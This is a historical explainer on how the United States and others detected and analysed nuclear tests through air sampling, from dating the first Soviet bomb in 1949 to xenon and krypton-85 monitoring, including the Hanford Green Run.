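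A shorter-lived isotope gives a more precise date. Molybdenum-99 has a half-life of only 66 hours, so its ratio to zirconium-95 halves in about 2.9 days, and a 10 percent error in the ratio shifts the date by about 10 hours. But the molybdenum decays quickly, with about a tenth of it left when Tracerlab telephoned on 7 September and less than half a percent by 22 September. Flying the filter papers quickly to a laboratory therefore gave a more precise date as well as an earlier warning.

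The chemist also has to know the starting ratio, because an error in it shifts the date as much as an error in measurement. Fission produces the two isotopes in unequal numbers, and the proportions differ between uranium and plutonium, so Tracerlab calibrated its methods with material that Los Alamos had irradiated. Fractionation can also distort the ratio. Barium-140 descends from xenon-140, a gas, so debris far from the explosion tends to contain too much barium relative to zirconium, which makes it look younger than it is. Comparing several pairs of isotopes helps reveal such errors.

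### Tracing the air back to Asia

The date of the test did not show where it took place, and the Pacific filters showed only where the debris had arrived. Meteorologists in the US Weather Bureau's Special Projects Section, set up in 1948, had to trace the debris back to its source. This was their first major task, according to NOAA (2024), the US weather and ocean agency, whose Air Resources Laboratory grew out of the section.

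The method starts from the position, height and time at which an aircraft met the debris. The meteorologist works out the wind from weather maps for that height and traces the air back along its path by a few hours. He then reads the wind at the new position and repeats the step until he reaches the date of the explosion. He does the same for other aircraft, and the explosion should lie where the paths converge.

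The early part of the path was the hardest. Gordin writes that AFOAT-1 had no reliable wind measurements for the cloud's first few days, since the Soviet Union did not routinely release them. The analysts often had to substitute the geostrophic wind, a theoretical wind calculated from differences in air pressure. Air starts to flow from high pressure to low, and the earth's rotation deflects it until the two effects balance and the air flows along the lines of equal pressure. The speed is

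v = (1/ρf) × (Δp/Δx)

where ρ is the density of the air, Δp/Δx is the change in pressure over distance, and *f* depends on the earth's rotation and the latitude. At the latitude of Semipalatinsk and a height of 18,000 feet, a pressure difference of one millibar over 100 kilometres gives a wind of about 13 metres per second. At that speed air would cover the 5,700 kilometres from Semipalatinsk to the sea east of Kamchatka in about five days, which matches the date of the first filter.

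Real winds depart from this balance, and the analysts knew that the calculated speed could be wrong by 25 percent in either direction. At 13 metres per second, a 25 percent error adds up to more than 800 kilometres over three days. An error in the date matters even more, because dating the explosion two days earlier moves its estimated position more than 2,000 kilometres upwind.

The analysts therefore presented their results as probabilities, on maps of the Soviet Union coloured with crayon. *Semipalatinsk Then and Now* (Wellerstein, 2012) reproduces one that shows the percentage probability that the explosion took place in each area, if it happened on 29 August. Together the maps covered longitudes from 35 to 170 degrees east, a band about 9,700 kilometres wide at the latitude of Semipalatinsk and nearly the full width of the country.

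The central estimate was much more accurate than this range suggests. According to NOAA, it missed the actual site by about 5 percent of the length of the path, compared with a usual error of about 20 percent. For a path of 6,000 kilometres, that is 300 kilometres instead of 1,200. Since the winds were so uncertain, some of this accuracy must have been luck.

### The dates compared

The analysts reached the following dates for an explosion that took place at 0100 Greenwich Mean Time on 29 August.

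| Source of the estimate | Date of the explosion |
|---|---|
| Tracerlab | 29 August, 0000 GMT |
| AFOAT-1, 19 September | 27 to 30 August |
| General Vandenberg, about 22 September | 26 to 29 August |
| Naval Research Laboratory, 22 September | Probably not earlier than 24 August |
| Weather Bureau, 29 September | 27 to 29 August |
| Los Alamos, 4 October | Debris probably one month old or less |

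All the ranges include the true date, but some are much wider than others. Invention & Technology reports that Tracerlab's figure missed by one hour. Calculating the time that precisely would require knowing even the ratio of molybdenum to zirconium to within 1 percent, so luck again played a part.

AFOAT-1's analysts combined the isotope ratios with the wind calculations and settled on 27 August as the most probable date, instead of adopting Tracerlab's date. Gordin writes that the Americans believed this until the mid-1950s. The wind calculations probably made the estimate less accurate. In a comment on Wellerstein's article, Mike Lehman, who was writing a history of the detection system, suggests the error also had another cause, that physicists in 1949 did not yet know the half-lives and decay chains well enough, though he calls this partly speculation.

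Acoustic recordings eventually confirmed the explosion. In September 1949, AFOAT-1 searched the records of the Army's acoustic stations and the Coast and Geodetic Survey's seismographs and found no sign of it. Northrup and Rock report that a closer examination later found weak acoustic signals at two stations. This second search was easier because the debris had shown analysts which few days of recordings to study.

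The order in which a sound wave reaches a station's microphones shows the direction it came from. Lines drawn in those directions from two stations cross at the source, and the travel time then gives the time of the explosion. The records placed Joe-1 at Semipalatinsk at 0100 GMT on 29 August. Burr says this was accurate to within 100 miles (160 kilometres) and 10 minutes. The two margins are consistent, since sound travels roughly 110 miles in 10 minutes.

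The acoustic records also put the yield at about 20 kilotons, close to the 22 kilotons accepted today. Invention & Technology says that the quantity of debris and the weather patterns had already given a decent estimate of about 20 kilotons. But Northrup and Rock write that nobody could determine the yield closely without acoustic or seismic data. Their account is more plausible, because an estimate from debris requires knowing how much of the cloud the filters had sampled.

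The bomb exploded above ground on 29 August. Seismographs recorded nothing useful, and the evidence that reached American scientists on 3 September was dust. Some popular accounts instead credit seismographs with the detection. RallyPoint's *Truman announces Soviets have exploded a nuclear device*, for example, wrongly says that American scientists recorded seismic waves from an underground test on 3 September.

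### A bomb, and a plutonium bomb

Fission products in the air could also have come from an accident at a Soviet reactor or plutonium plant. Hillenkoetter had listed that possibility, and AFOAT-1 needed to rule it out before anyone announced publicly that the Soviet Union had a bomb.

The main test was whether the fission products had all formed at the same time, as they do in a bomb but not in a steadily running reactor. After a reactor has run for about a year, the barium-140, zirconium-95 and molybdenum-99 in its fuel each decay about as fast as they form. If fission produced equal numbers of atoms of each, their activities would then be equal.

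A chemist who mistook this material for bomb debris would calculate contradictory ages. The ratio of barium to zirconium, which starts at 5 in a bomb, would be 1, implying an age of 37 days. The ratio of molybdenum to zirconium, which starts at about 23, would also be 1, implying an age of 13 days. The dates calculated from the September 1949 filters agreed. A sudden burst of fission in an otherwise unused reactor could produce the same agreement, so the analysts also looked at what had undergone fission and what other material had been present.

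When plutonium-239 splits, the lighter group of fragments has somewhat higher masses than when uranium-235 splits, so plutonium produces at least ten times as much ruthenium-106 and silver-111. Tracerlab and the Navy both concluded from the debris that the bomb had probably used plutonium.

The evidence for natural uranium came from neptunium-239, a short-lived isotope that forms as uranium-238 turns into plutonium-239. Less than 2 percent of it remained within two weeks of the explosion. Tracerlab had not yet calibrated its measurements for neptunium. Northrup and Rock describe a hurried call to Los Alamos, which irradiated the necessary material over the weekend of 10 September and delivered it on the Monday. Tracerlab could then conclude that the bomb had contained a large amount of natural uranium as well as plutonium. This combination resembled the American bombs exploded at Alamogordo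 and Nagasaki, and Invention & Technology treats the resemblance as a sign of Soviet espionage.

Direct proof of plutonium came later, from the Kodiak rainwater. Friedman and colleagues describe how Richard Baus and Luther Lockhart separated a sample that gave only about 10 counts per minute of alpha particles, the heavy particles that plutonium emits. Another Navy physicist, Maurice Shapiro, measured the tracks the particles left in thick photographic emulsion. Track length depends on a particle's energy, and these lengths were consistent with plutonium. Los Alamos purified the sample, and a chemist at the University of California found that its mixture of plutonium isotopes pointed to an explosion rather than a reactor accident.

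The finding that Joe-1 was a plutonium bomb stayed top secret for more than a dozen years, although it nearly became public within two months. On 28 October 1949, Sumner Pike, a member of the Atomic Energy Commission, mentioned it casually in an after-dinner speech to a conference on Geiger counters. Reporters were present, but apparently nobody without clearance noticed.

### The Bush panel and the announcement

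John Manley of Los Alamos later recalled that by 14 September, 95 percent of the experts working on the data believed the debris came from a bomb. The Air Force still wanted an outside judgement, so it asked Vannevar Bush, who had run American military research during the war, to chair a panel. The panel included Oppenheimer, who in 1947 had doubted that anyone could detect a distant explosion.

Lloyd Zumwalt, the head of Tracerlab's Berkeley laboratory, and Frederick Henriques presented the results of two weeks of analysis to the panel, which also heard from Los Alamos, the Navy and the British. The panel considered several other explanations for the debris and found none technically likely. It concluded that the evidence was consistent with an atomic bomb, similar in nuclear composition to the one at Alamogordo, having exploded somewhere in Asia between the 35th and 170th meridians.

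According to the archive's record of the U.S. Air Force's *Long Range Detection of Atomic Explosions* (1949), Doyle Northrup, AFOAT-1's technical director, signed his technical memorandum on 19 September, and the panel wrote its letter the next day. General Vandenberg, the Air Force's Chief of Staff, forwarded both to the Secretary of Defense with a covering memorandum in which he wrote that he believed an atomic bomb had exploded over the Asian land mass. Truman received confirmation on 20 September, according to *Invention & Technology*, or on 21 September, according to Lynch's *How the U.S. Found Out About Russia's First Nuclear Test* (2019).

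Wellerstein writes that Truman at first preferred not to announce the test, but changed his mind because he feared that the Soviets would announce it first and win a propaganda victory. On 23 September officials met in the office of Stephen Early, the President's secretary, to discuss the wording and timing. Someone proposed waiting a few days for more complete chemical results. Before they decided, Early learned by telephone that a rumour of the test had reached the news wires and would be public within an hour. He told the meeting that the announcement had to go out immediately.

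In *Statement by President Truman in Response to First Soviet Nuclear Test* (1949), Truman announced that the government had evidence of an atomic explosion in the Soviet Union "within recent weeks". The rest of the statement says that the government had always expected other countries to develop atomic energy, and calls for international control. Truman did not give the date or exact location of the explosion, or say how it was detected. He also never used the word "bomb", which Wellerstein attributes to his apparent doubt that the Soviet Union had a real, working weapon.

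### What Moscow had expected

Stalin had no plan to announce the test, although Truman feared that he would. According to Burr, the Soviet leaders wanted secrecy to avoid giving the United States a reason to speed up its own nuclear programme. They did not know that the United States had a system for detecting tests, and Truman's statement probably stunned them. In their public reply, they did not admit to a test and tried to give the impression that the Soviet Union had possessed the bomb since 1947.

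Soviet leaders had hoped to avoid the American reaction that followed. Early in 1950 Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb, and that April a government policy paper, NSC 68, called for a very large increase in military spending.

The US government kept the method secret for years, although journalists guessed that some mechanical means of detection existed. The Soviet Union learned the method sooner because, Burr writes, spies at the British Embassy revealed it.

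## What did air sampling reveal about later Soviet tests?

Air sampling showed that later Soviet tests had taken place, and chemists and bomb designers used the debris to work out what kind of bomb had exploded. Russian histories published since the Cold War make it possible to check what they concluded.

Burr's *Documents on the U.S. Atomic Energy Detection System* names Kim Philby as the spy at the British Embassy who told Moscow about the filters in 1949. The warning helped Soviet leaders little, because they could not hide the debris of a bomb exploded in the open air. Truman announced the second test on 3 October 1951, and this time Stalin confirmed it in *Pravda* three days later.

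The table compares American conclusions with the later disclosures. All four devices used implosion, which squeezes the core to make it explode. The last two also drew energy from fusion, the joining of light nuclei such as those of heavy hydrogen.

| Test | American conclusion | Later disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Joe-2, 24 September 1951 | Plutonium core, about 40 kilotons | Plutonium core, 38 kilotons |
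| Joe-3, 18 October 1951 | Core of plutonium and uranium-235, about 40 kilotons | The same materials, 41 kilotons |
| Joe-4, 12 August 1953 | One stage, at most 20 percent of the energy from fusion, apparently about 1,000 kilotons | One stage, 15 to 20 percent from fusion, 400 kilotons |
| 22 November 1955 | True hydrogen bomb | Two-stage hydrogen bomb, about 1,600 kilotons |

### The two bombs of 1951

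A Defense Department panel reviewed AFOAT-1's first results on Joe-2 within ten days of the test. According to Burr, AFOAT-1 had identified another implosion bomb like Joe-1 and had used its acoustic stations to place the explosion at 48° north, 80° east. This was roughly 300 kilometres from the true site, close enough to point to Semipalatinsk.

Accounts disagree about what the bomb's core was made of. Invention & Technology says it was uranium-235 rather than plutonium, and Burr says the 1951 review missed the uranium-235 in the weapon. Russian histories say the core contained only plutonium, and that the bomb was nearly twice as powerful as Joe-1 because its designers had improved the explosives around the core.

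The CIA's *The Soviet Atomic Energy Program to Mid-1957* (1954) supports the Russian version. It refers to "composite and pure plutonium weapons using principles tested in 1951". A composite weapon has both plutonium and uranium-235 in its core. The Soviet Union tested only two bombs that year, and the accounts agree that Joe-3 was the composite one, so almost certainly Joe-2 was the pure plutonium bomb and the review had not missed anything.

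An aircraft dropped Joe-3, which exploded about 400 metres above the ground. The CIA's description suggests that analysts had enough debris to identify both materials, although Oppenheimer had doubted in 1947 that anyone could collect debris from a high burst.

Joe-3 also showed that the Soviet Union could enrich uranium, but not how much it was producing. In 1954 the CIA still listed enrichment capacity among the most serious gaps in its evidence, and it estimated the stockpile by averaging several possible values. It knew more about the plutonium. Its estimate that year mentions the "high irradiation level" of the plutonium in a bomb tested on 3 September 1953, meaning the fuel had spent a long time in a reactor. Analysts could have learned this from the mixture of plutonium isotopes in the debris.

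Knowing the designs mattered because the total yield of an arsenal built from the same material depends on the design. The CIA calculated that by the end of 1953 the Soviet Union could have had 180 bombs of the 1951 types, with a total yield of 7.2 million tons of TNT. If it had used the designs tested in 1953, the total would have been 16.5 million tons.

### Was Joe-4 a hydrogen bomb?

On 8 August 1953 Georgi Malenkov, the Soviet premier, announced that the United States no longer had a monopoly on the hydrogen bomb. Joe-4 exploded four days later. Lewis Strauss, by then chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, said on 20 August that the test had involved both fission and fusion, and Soviet newspapers called the device a hydrogen bomb.

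The United States had exploded its first hydrogen bomb, Mike, in November 1952, with a yield of 10.4 megatons (equivalent to 10.4 million tons of TNT). Mike had two stages. The first, an atomic bomb, compressed and ignited the second, a separate mass of fusion fuel. Designers could make such a weapon almost as powerful as they liked. In a single-stage device, the fusion fuel is part of the atomic bomb, which limits the yield. American officials needed to know which kind the Soviet Union had built.

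Los Alamos had by then overtaken Tracerlab in the analysis of debris. Hans Bethe, who had led the laboratory's theoretical work during the war, chaired the committee that studied Joe-4. Carson Mark, his successor at the laboratory, recalled in an interview quoted by Invention & Technology that Bethe and Enrico Fermi both worked on the problem for a considerable time, with several others "sitting around a table". They tried to work out what kind of device would have left the debris. The United States could compare it with debris from its own bombs, whose designs it knew.

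The group concluded that ordinary high explosives had compressed the device and that it contained alternating layers of uranium and fusion fuel. Bethe recognised the arrangement because Edward Teller had proposed a similar design called the Alarm Clock. American physicists considered the design a dead end, and Mark said the reconstruction "didn't lead us to want to emulate it".

Neither man explained in these interviews which measurements had been decisive. Invention & Technology cites two specialists from outside the group. Howard Morland suggests that the weaker compression in Joe-4 would have left markedly fewer products of nuclear reactions. Carey Sublette points to einsteinium and fermium, which scientists first found in Mike's debris and which were absent from Joe-4's. These elements form when uranium nuclei absorb many neutrons in quick succession, which requires the extreme conditions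 of a two-stage explosion.

The group's main conclusion was correct. The group attributed no more than 20 percent of the energy to fusion, according to the Nuclear Museum, and Nuclear Weapon Archive puts the true share at 15 to 20 percent. The yield was harder to determine. In its 1954 estimate, the CIA assumed that future Soviet weapons would have about the same power as the models tested, and the largest weapon it listed was one megaton. If that figure represents Joe-4, it was two and a half times too high. Burr quotes American officials telling Canada in 1957 that their yield estimates were normally reliable to within a factor of two.

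Analysts could also misjudge why a bomb had been built. George Cowan, a leading debris analyst at Los Alamos, thought the Soviets had rushed to build Joe-4 in response to Mike. The Soviets had hoped to test the design in 1952, and had realised by 1951, well before Mike, that they would not be ready.

The finding mattered politically because Strauss cited Joe-4 as proof that the American hydrogen bomb had been urgent. In *Comments on The History of the H-Bomb*, Bethe complains that Strauss kept calling Joe-4 a true, deliverable hydrogen bomb. Herbert York, a former director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, later argued publicly that it was not one, and *Soviet Thermonuclear Development* published further Soviet test data supporting him.

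### The two-stage bomb of 1955

Bethe dates the first true Soviet hydrogen bomb to late 1955. Russian accounts confirm that the bomb dropped on 22 November had two stages. Its designers reduced the yield for the test from about three megatons to about 1.6.

Less has been published about the American analysis of this debris than about the analysis of Joe-4. The best-known account concerns Britain, which received samples from the United States. In *The H-Bomb*, Hirsch and Mathews (1990) report that Bethe recalled British scientists telling him in 1960 that they had learned the principle of their own hydrogen bomb from this debris, after finding signs that the fusion fuel was very strongly compressed. The account is secondhand, and Bethe gave it almost thirty years after the conversation.

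De Geer (1991), in *The Radioactive Signature of the Hydrogen Bomb*, doubts that signs of compression would have been enough. Swedish physicists had worked out from theory that the fuel must be highly compressed, but they had not discovered how to compress it.

Bethe also believed that the Soviet Union had learned from Mike's debris. Mark disagreed, according to Time's *The Master Spy Who Failed*. Soviet measurements support Mark's view. One sample of Mike's debris, collected over the Soviet Union in March 1953, contained about 0.5 microcuries of radioactivity, but a thorough isotopic analysis required about 50 microcuries.

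### Sampling at higher altitudes

Megaton explosions carry much of their debris into the stratosphere, far above the 18,000 feet at which a B-29 had found traces of Joe-1. The United States used jet aircraft to reach this debris. A squadron formed in 1953 to sample the clouds of American tests first flew F-84G fighters, then B-57 bombers, and from 1957 the long-winged RB-57D. U-2 spy planes could collect samples above 60,000 feet (18 kilometres), and some of their flights looked for krypton-85 instead of bomb debris.

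Filters still could not catch gases, so from 1953 to 1956 the United States also used balloons, in a programme called Grab Bag. General Mills, a food company with a balloon division, built them. A helium balloon carried an empty plastic envelope to 80,000 feet (24 kilometres), where a blower took an hour or two to fill it with 33,000 cubic feet (930 cubic metres) of thin air. On the way down, a fan pushed the air into a tough fabric container, where it shrank to about 1,000 cubic feet (28 cubic metres). A ground crew then transferred it to pressurised bottles, and a laboratory tested it for short-lived xenon and krypton.

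According to the project's own account, the first complete flight collected debris from Joe-4 over Minnesota on 14 August 1953, two days after the explosion. Either the date or the identification of the debris is probably wrong, because even by the shortest route, over the Arctic, the debris would have had to travel some 9,400 kilometres at nearly 200 kilometres an hour, and summer winds at the height of the flight are usually light. More than 200 further flights followed.

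Air sampling of the last large series of Soviet atmospheric tests, in autumn 1961, gave evidence of how the bombs were designed. In the State Department's *Report of Foreign Weapons Evaluation Group*, a panel chaired by Bethe found that more than half of the small bombs that had yielded debris showed signs of boosting. This technique uses a little fusion fuel to release extra neutrons, which split more of the uranium or plutonium. The panel still wanted better evidence of how the larger bombs' stages worked, and it endorsed hazardous flights to take measurements close to the explosions.

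The State Department's *Addendum to December 20 Report of NSAM 205 Committee* counts 66 Soviet tests between August and December 1962, 35 of them below 100 kilotons. It reports that analysts obtained debris from 30 of those 35, though several samples were too poor for a reliable evaluation. The smallest explosions were the hardest to confirm. American intelligence counted three very weak events in July 1962 as tests, but later decided that they might not have been nuclear.

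### How underground testing contained the debris

In the 1963 Limited Test Ban Treaty, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The treaty still allowed underground tests, as long as no radioactive debris spread beyond the testing country's borders.

Before an underground test, workers block the shaft or tunnel with material such as gravel and cement to stop gas and dust from blowing out. The explosion vaporises and melts the rock around it, leaving a cavity. Much of the molten rock collects at the bottom and cools into glass, trapping most of the fission products that would otherwise become airborne dust. The roof usually collapses and fills the cavity with rubble.

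Teller had opposed the treaty, and later regretted not telling the Senate in 1963 what American intelligence would lose under it. After testing moved underground, "that source of knowledge dried up completely". Seismographs could still detect the explosions, but chemists had no material from them to analyse.

Invention & Technology likewise says that the treaty ended the era of airborne detection, which is largely true of Soviet weapon designs, but the sampling continued. According to Burr, the United States expanded its network after 1963, partly because the Kennedy administration had promised the Senate to police the treaty. It installed air filters at some of its embassies, sometimes without the host government's consent. France and China, which had not signed, kept testing in the atmosphere.

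Sweden had a similar system, with eight filter stations on the ground and sampling equipment on fighter aircraft. De Geer writes that its main purpose was to detect debris escaping from underground tests, a process called venting. It also detected debris from atmospheric tests. Swedish aircraft collected the first traces of debris from a four-megaton Chinese bomb eight days after it exploded in November 1976. A sample taken the next day at an altitude of 14 kilometres contained 35 gamma-emitting isotopes.

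### Radioactive xenon

Xenon stays a gas, so it can seep up through cracks in the rock for weeks, especially when falling air pressure at the surface draws gas out of the ground. Xenon-133 has a half-life of 5.2 days, which is long enough for it to reach a distant station but too short for it to build up in the air from year to year. Nuclear reactors and factories that make medical isotopes also release it, so analysts have to compare several xenon isotopes and trace the wind back to a possible source.

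North Korea's first test, on 9 October 2006, had a yield of less than a kiloton. Two days later, an American aircraft collected radioactive debris, which the US government used to confirm that the explosion had been nuclear. After the second test, in May 2009, seismographs recorded a larger explosion, but the test-ban treaty organisation's stations detected no xenon attributable to it.

The third test took place on 12 February 2013, and the stations again found nothing at first. Fifty-five days later, a station at Takasaki in Japan, about 1,000 kilometres from the test site, detected xenon-133 and xenon-131m, a longer-lived form of xenon. The ratio of the two was consistent with fission more than 50 days earlier. By then only about one part in 1,400 of the original xenon-133 remained.

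Anders Ringbom of the Swedish Defence Research Agency and his colleagues calculated that the gas had escaped seven to eight weeks after the explosion, in more than one release. Each release contained about 0.7 TBq of xenon-131m, or 1 to 10 percent of the xenon that a ten-kiloton explosion would have produced. The researchers could not tell whether the bomb had used uranium or plutonium, because the two produce almost the same amount of xenon-133 (in 6.7 percent of fissions for uranium-235 and 7.0 percent for plutonium-239), and after so long the remaining gas held no other evidence of which was used.

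### Allegations of secret tests

Xenon evidence can also lead to disputes. In 2012 Lars-Erik De Geer argued that xenon and its decay products, detected in South Korea, Japan and Russia in May 2010, came from a secret North Korean explosion of 50 to 200 tons. American seismologists searched the records for that period and found no explosion close to that size. A well-muffled test could explain the lack of a seismic signal, but the gas might have come from another source.

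More recent allegations have come without any such measurements. In an interview broadcast on 2 November 2025, President Trump said Russia and China were secretly testing deep underground. On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary of state for arms control, told a disarmament conference in Geneva that China had conducted a nuclear explosive test on 22 June 2020 and had prepared for others with yields in the hundreds of tons. He said China had hidden its testing by decoupling, which means exploding a device in a large cavity to weaken the seismic waves. China denied the charge.

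The evidence American officials described that month was seismic. Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, cited a signal of magnitude 2.75 recorded in Kazakhstan. The test-ban treaty organisation replied that its station there had recorded two very small events 12 seconds apart, and that it could not determine their cause from those data alone. It said its network can reliably detect nuclear tests of about 500 tons or more, and that both events were far below that level.

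Neither official presented radioactive evidence, but its absence does little to show that no test took place. A 300-ton explosion produces only about 3 percent as much xenon as a ten-kiloton one, and a well-sealed tunnel could keep nearly all of it underground. Any xenon-133 from a June 2020 test would have been undetectable by 2026, after nearly 400 half-lives, so radioactive evidence from the air would have to come from samples collected in the weeks after the alleged test.

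## Why did intelligence services turn to krypton-85?

After September 1949 the United States knew that the Soviet Union could build an atomic bomb, but not how many it could build. Bomb debris could not show how many, because filter papers collect material only from bombs that have exploded, and chemists learn from it what those bombs contained. If a country with five bombs and a country with 500 each tested two a year, they could leave the same debris.

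The amount of plutonium a country has separated limits how many plutonium bombs it can have. At one significant quantity (8 kilograms) each, 800 kilograms is enough for 100 bombs. The limit is approximate because better designs need less plutonium, and it doesn't cover bombs made only with uranium-235. Enrichment plants sort uranium atoms without splitting them, so they release no krypton, and analysts had to estimate their output in other ways.

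Direct evidence about the plants was scarce. In the CIA's *Mission to Birch Woods*, an intelligence officer recalls proposing, after the first Soviet test, to photograph the nuclear sites in the Urals from a B-25 bomber. It would take off from Iran, and the crew would ditch it beside an aircraft carrier in the Barents Sea. Dean Acheson, the Secretary of State, had refused permission by 30 December 1949. Later, it helped to interview German scientists who had worked in the Soviet Union, an effort Schoeppner lists as Operation Dragon Return. The archive that published Arneson's comments on the Soviet ore shortage also holds three CIA reports based entirely on such interviews from 1954 and 1955.

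### Choosing a gas

A useful gas must be plentiful in the fuel when workers dissolve it, escape from the plant, stay in the air long enough to be collected, and stand out against the background. The table compares four candidates. Its release shares for iodine, tritium and krypton come from a table that Schoeppner reproduces. The iodine figure there is for iodine-129, which behaves chemically like iodine-131.

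| Gas | Half-life | Left after 90 days of cooling | Share released | Fate in the air |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xenon-133 | 5.2 days | 1 part in 160,000 | Practically all | Stays until it decays |
| Iodine-131 | 8 days | 1 part in 2,400 | 8% | Rain washes it out |
| Tritium | 12.3 years | 99% | 30% | Much of it ends up in water |
| Krypton-85 | 10.7 years | 98% | 100% | Stays until it decays |

Luis Alvarez had looked for xenon-133 over Germany, but the gas is a poor sign of reprocessing because almost all of it decays while the fuel cools.

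Iodine-131 lasts a little longer, but filters can hold it back, and what escapes soon settles. Grazing animals concentrate it in their thyroid glands, so it can turn up in livestock even when there is too little in the air to measure. Schoeppner considers this method of detection too slow and unreliable. Bomb tests also produce iodine-131, and by November 1954 many people were finding iodine from Soviet tests in the thyroids of sheep and cattle, according to the minutes of the Atomic Energy Commission's General Advisory Committee (1954). Iodine-129 lasts for millions of years, so it is barely radioactive. The fuel for one bomb's worth of plutonium releases about a hundred million times more activity as krypton-85 than as iodine-129.

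Tritium comes closest to krypton, but the same fuel releases only about one eighty-fifth as much tritium as krypton to the air, measured by activity. Most of the remaining tritium leaves in liquid waste. Schoeppner gives a detection range for tritium of about 10 kilometres, and only for plants that separate more than 15 significant quantities a year. Ruthenium-106 is the most radioactive substance in the release table, with 16 times the activity of the krypton, but filters stop all but about a billionth of it.

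Krypton-85 is easier to find than any of these, and plant operators had little reason to trap it. Removing an inert gas from a large plant's exhaust was difficult and expensive, and safety did not require it because living things do not metabolise krypton (Dorling, 2016, *Atomic Spies in Southern Skies*). American analysts therefore thought the Soviet Union was unlikely to suppress it, provided nobody in Moscow learned that they were measuring it.

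### The Green Run

The Air Force first tried to detect plutonium plants by flying through their exhaust. The federal Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments (ACHRE) reconstructed these trials from official records in the 1990s. In late 1948 and early 1949, aircraft made 20 sampling flights near the nuclear plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and three near Hanford. The aircraft detected radioactive releases up to 15 miles (24 kilometres) from Oak Ridge but no more than two miles (three kilometres) from Hanford, which had reduced its emissions.

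On 25 October 1949, representatives of the Air Force, the Atomic Energy Commission and General Electric, which ran Hanford, agreed to make a larger release on purpose. They called it the Green Run, after the "green", or barely cooled, fuel. Early on 3 December, workers dissolved fuel that had cooled for only 16 days instead of the usual 90 to 100. They also left off the scrubbers that normally removed about 90 percent of the iodine from the exhaust.

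After 16 days, a quarter of the iodine-131 remains, about 600 times as much as after 90 days. Without the scrubbers, the same fuel would have released about 6,000 times as much iodine as in normal operation. Roughly 8,000 curies (300 TBq) went up the stack, almost certainly Hanford's largest single-day release, although the plant had released nearly 685,000 curies in total between 1944 and 1947.

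The planners wanted dry weather and a light to moderate west or south-west wind, with a layer of warmer air above to keep the plume low but off the ground. The weather turned out differently, but Jack Healy, whose filters had caught debris from the Soviet test that September, decided to go ahead anyway. The plume hung over the area for several days until a storm front carried it away to the north-north-east. It contaminated the ground near the stack much more than anyone had expected. It also contaminated the monitoring equipment, which made it hard to tell radioactivity in the surroundings from that on the instruments.

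The aircraft nevertheless detected the gases more than 100 miles (160 kilometres) away. Healy and his co-author estimated in their 1950 report that good weather might have increased this distance up to tenfold. A Soviet plant that let its fuel cool and filtered its exhaust would have been much harder to detect.

### The people downwind

Nobody warned the people living around Hanford. Radioactivity on plants reached 400 times the long-term limit then used to protect livestock, and animal thyroids held up to about 80 times the permissible amount of iodine. Scientists did not yet know that most of people's dose would come from the milk of cows grazing on contaminated pasture, so the planners could not have allowed for it. Herbert Parker, Hanford's manager, called the risk "negligible" in his monthly report, but added that his radiation safety staff would resist doing it again.

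ACHRE's risk table gives an expected 0.04 fatal cancers among 30,000 exposed people, or about a 4 percent chance of one death in the group. The figure comes from a model because doctors cannot distinguish a cancer caused by this release from any other. For Hanford's far larger iodine releases of 1945 to 1947, the table gives about 1.6 thyroid cancers among 3,200 people.

The Green Run stayed secret until February 1986, when the Department of Energy released 19,000 pages of documents on Hanford's early operations. By the 1990s many residents did not believe official assurances. Tom Bailie, who farmed nearby, told the committee about a stretch of farms he called a "death mile", where he said every family had thyroid problems, handicapped children or cancer.

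Intelligence officers seem to have gained little from the Green Run. ACHRE found that the Air Force's classified histories of atomic intelligence describe the earlier flights at Oak Ridge and Hanford but omit the Green Run. A 1952 Atomic Energy Commission report on detection methods mentions it only as one of the occasions when a certain instrument was used. The report relied on Hanford's routine environmental surveys for ways of finding plutonium plants. ACHRE also judged that a plutonium plant releases too little radioactivity for aircraft to detect outside Soviet airspace, and flying inside it would have been risky.

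The Green Run was of little use as a trial for krypton, because dissolving the fuel 74 days early multiplied the iodine by hundreds but increased the krypton-85 by only a little over 1 percent. Schoeppner names a separate trial at Hanford, Operation Bluenose, that specifically targeted krypton-85 and also took place in 1949. According to Dorling, the later krypton monitoring programme was itself first called "Green Run", so the code names are easy to confuse.

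### From plume to total

By March 1951 AFOAT-1 had a plan for estimating Soviet plutonium production without having to catch a plume. In a memorandum to Robert LeBaron, the Defense Department's deputy for atomic energy, R. C. Maude and Doyle Northrup proposed measuring all the krypton-85 in the atmosphere, subtracting what Western plants had released, and attributing the rest to the Soviet Union. They could calculate Hanford's share and knew Canada's reasonably well. Britain had not released any yet, but they expected it to be processing a considerable amount of plutonium by that autumn. They hoped to measure the world total to within about 5 percent in six to eight months.

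This took much longer than they had hoped. A Defense Department panel reviewed the method that July. Burr notes that the panel gave krypton high priority but pointed out how little anyone knew about the gas's distribution in the atmosphere. The panel also wanted to locate individual Soviet plants, which is not possible from the world total of krypton-85 alone.

Western governments had to share their production figures for the subtraction to work. The United States could exchange information with Britain and Canada, but the French programme, which started later, made the calculation harder.

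Bomb tests were a further complication because they also release krypton-85. In a plutonium reactor, roughly one uranium atom splits for every plutonium atom formed, so 8 kilograms of plutonium come with about 8 kilograms of fission products. A megaton of fission makes about 57 kilograms of fission products. One large hydrogen bomb could therefore release as much krypton-85 as separating the plutonium for many smaller bombs.

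The United States had tested several such bombs in the Pacific in the spring of 1954. That November Kenneth Nichols, the Atomic Energy Commission's general manager, told the General Advisory Committee that the Commission would soon have to decide whether the krypton programme was worth continuing. He also asked how important the British were to it, and whether the two countries could exchange the information without revealing anything about weapons. His concern about weapons makes sense, because anyone subtracting the krypton from American tests would need to know how much of each bomb's energy came from fission.

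### The British flights

The programme continued, and Britain did much of the early flying. Schoeppner describes Operation Nomination, later renamed the Music Programme, in which the Royal Air Force used Canberra B6 jet bombers to collect air, usually above 6 kilometres. A compressor in the bomb bay, driven by air from the engines, filled pressure bottles, which were sent to Britain for analysis. Compressing the air let the aircraft carry the hundreds of litres needed for a krypton measurement.

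Schoeppner gives two reasons for sampling at high altitude. First, air takes a week or so to rise that far, and the plumes from separate releases mix together on the way. High-altitude air therefore gives a steadier average than air near the ground, which is needed to estimate the total. The second reason, that nobody could shoot the aircraft down, is less convincing. Soviet fighters of the 1950s could fly well above 6 kilometres, and in May 1960 the Soviet Union shot down a U-2, which flew far higher than a Canberra.

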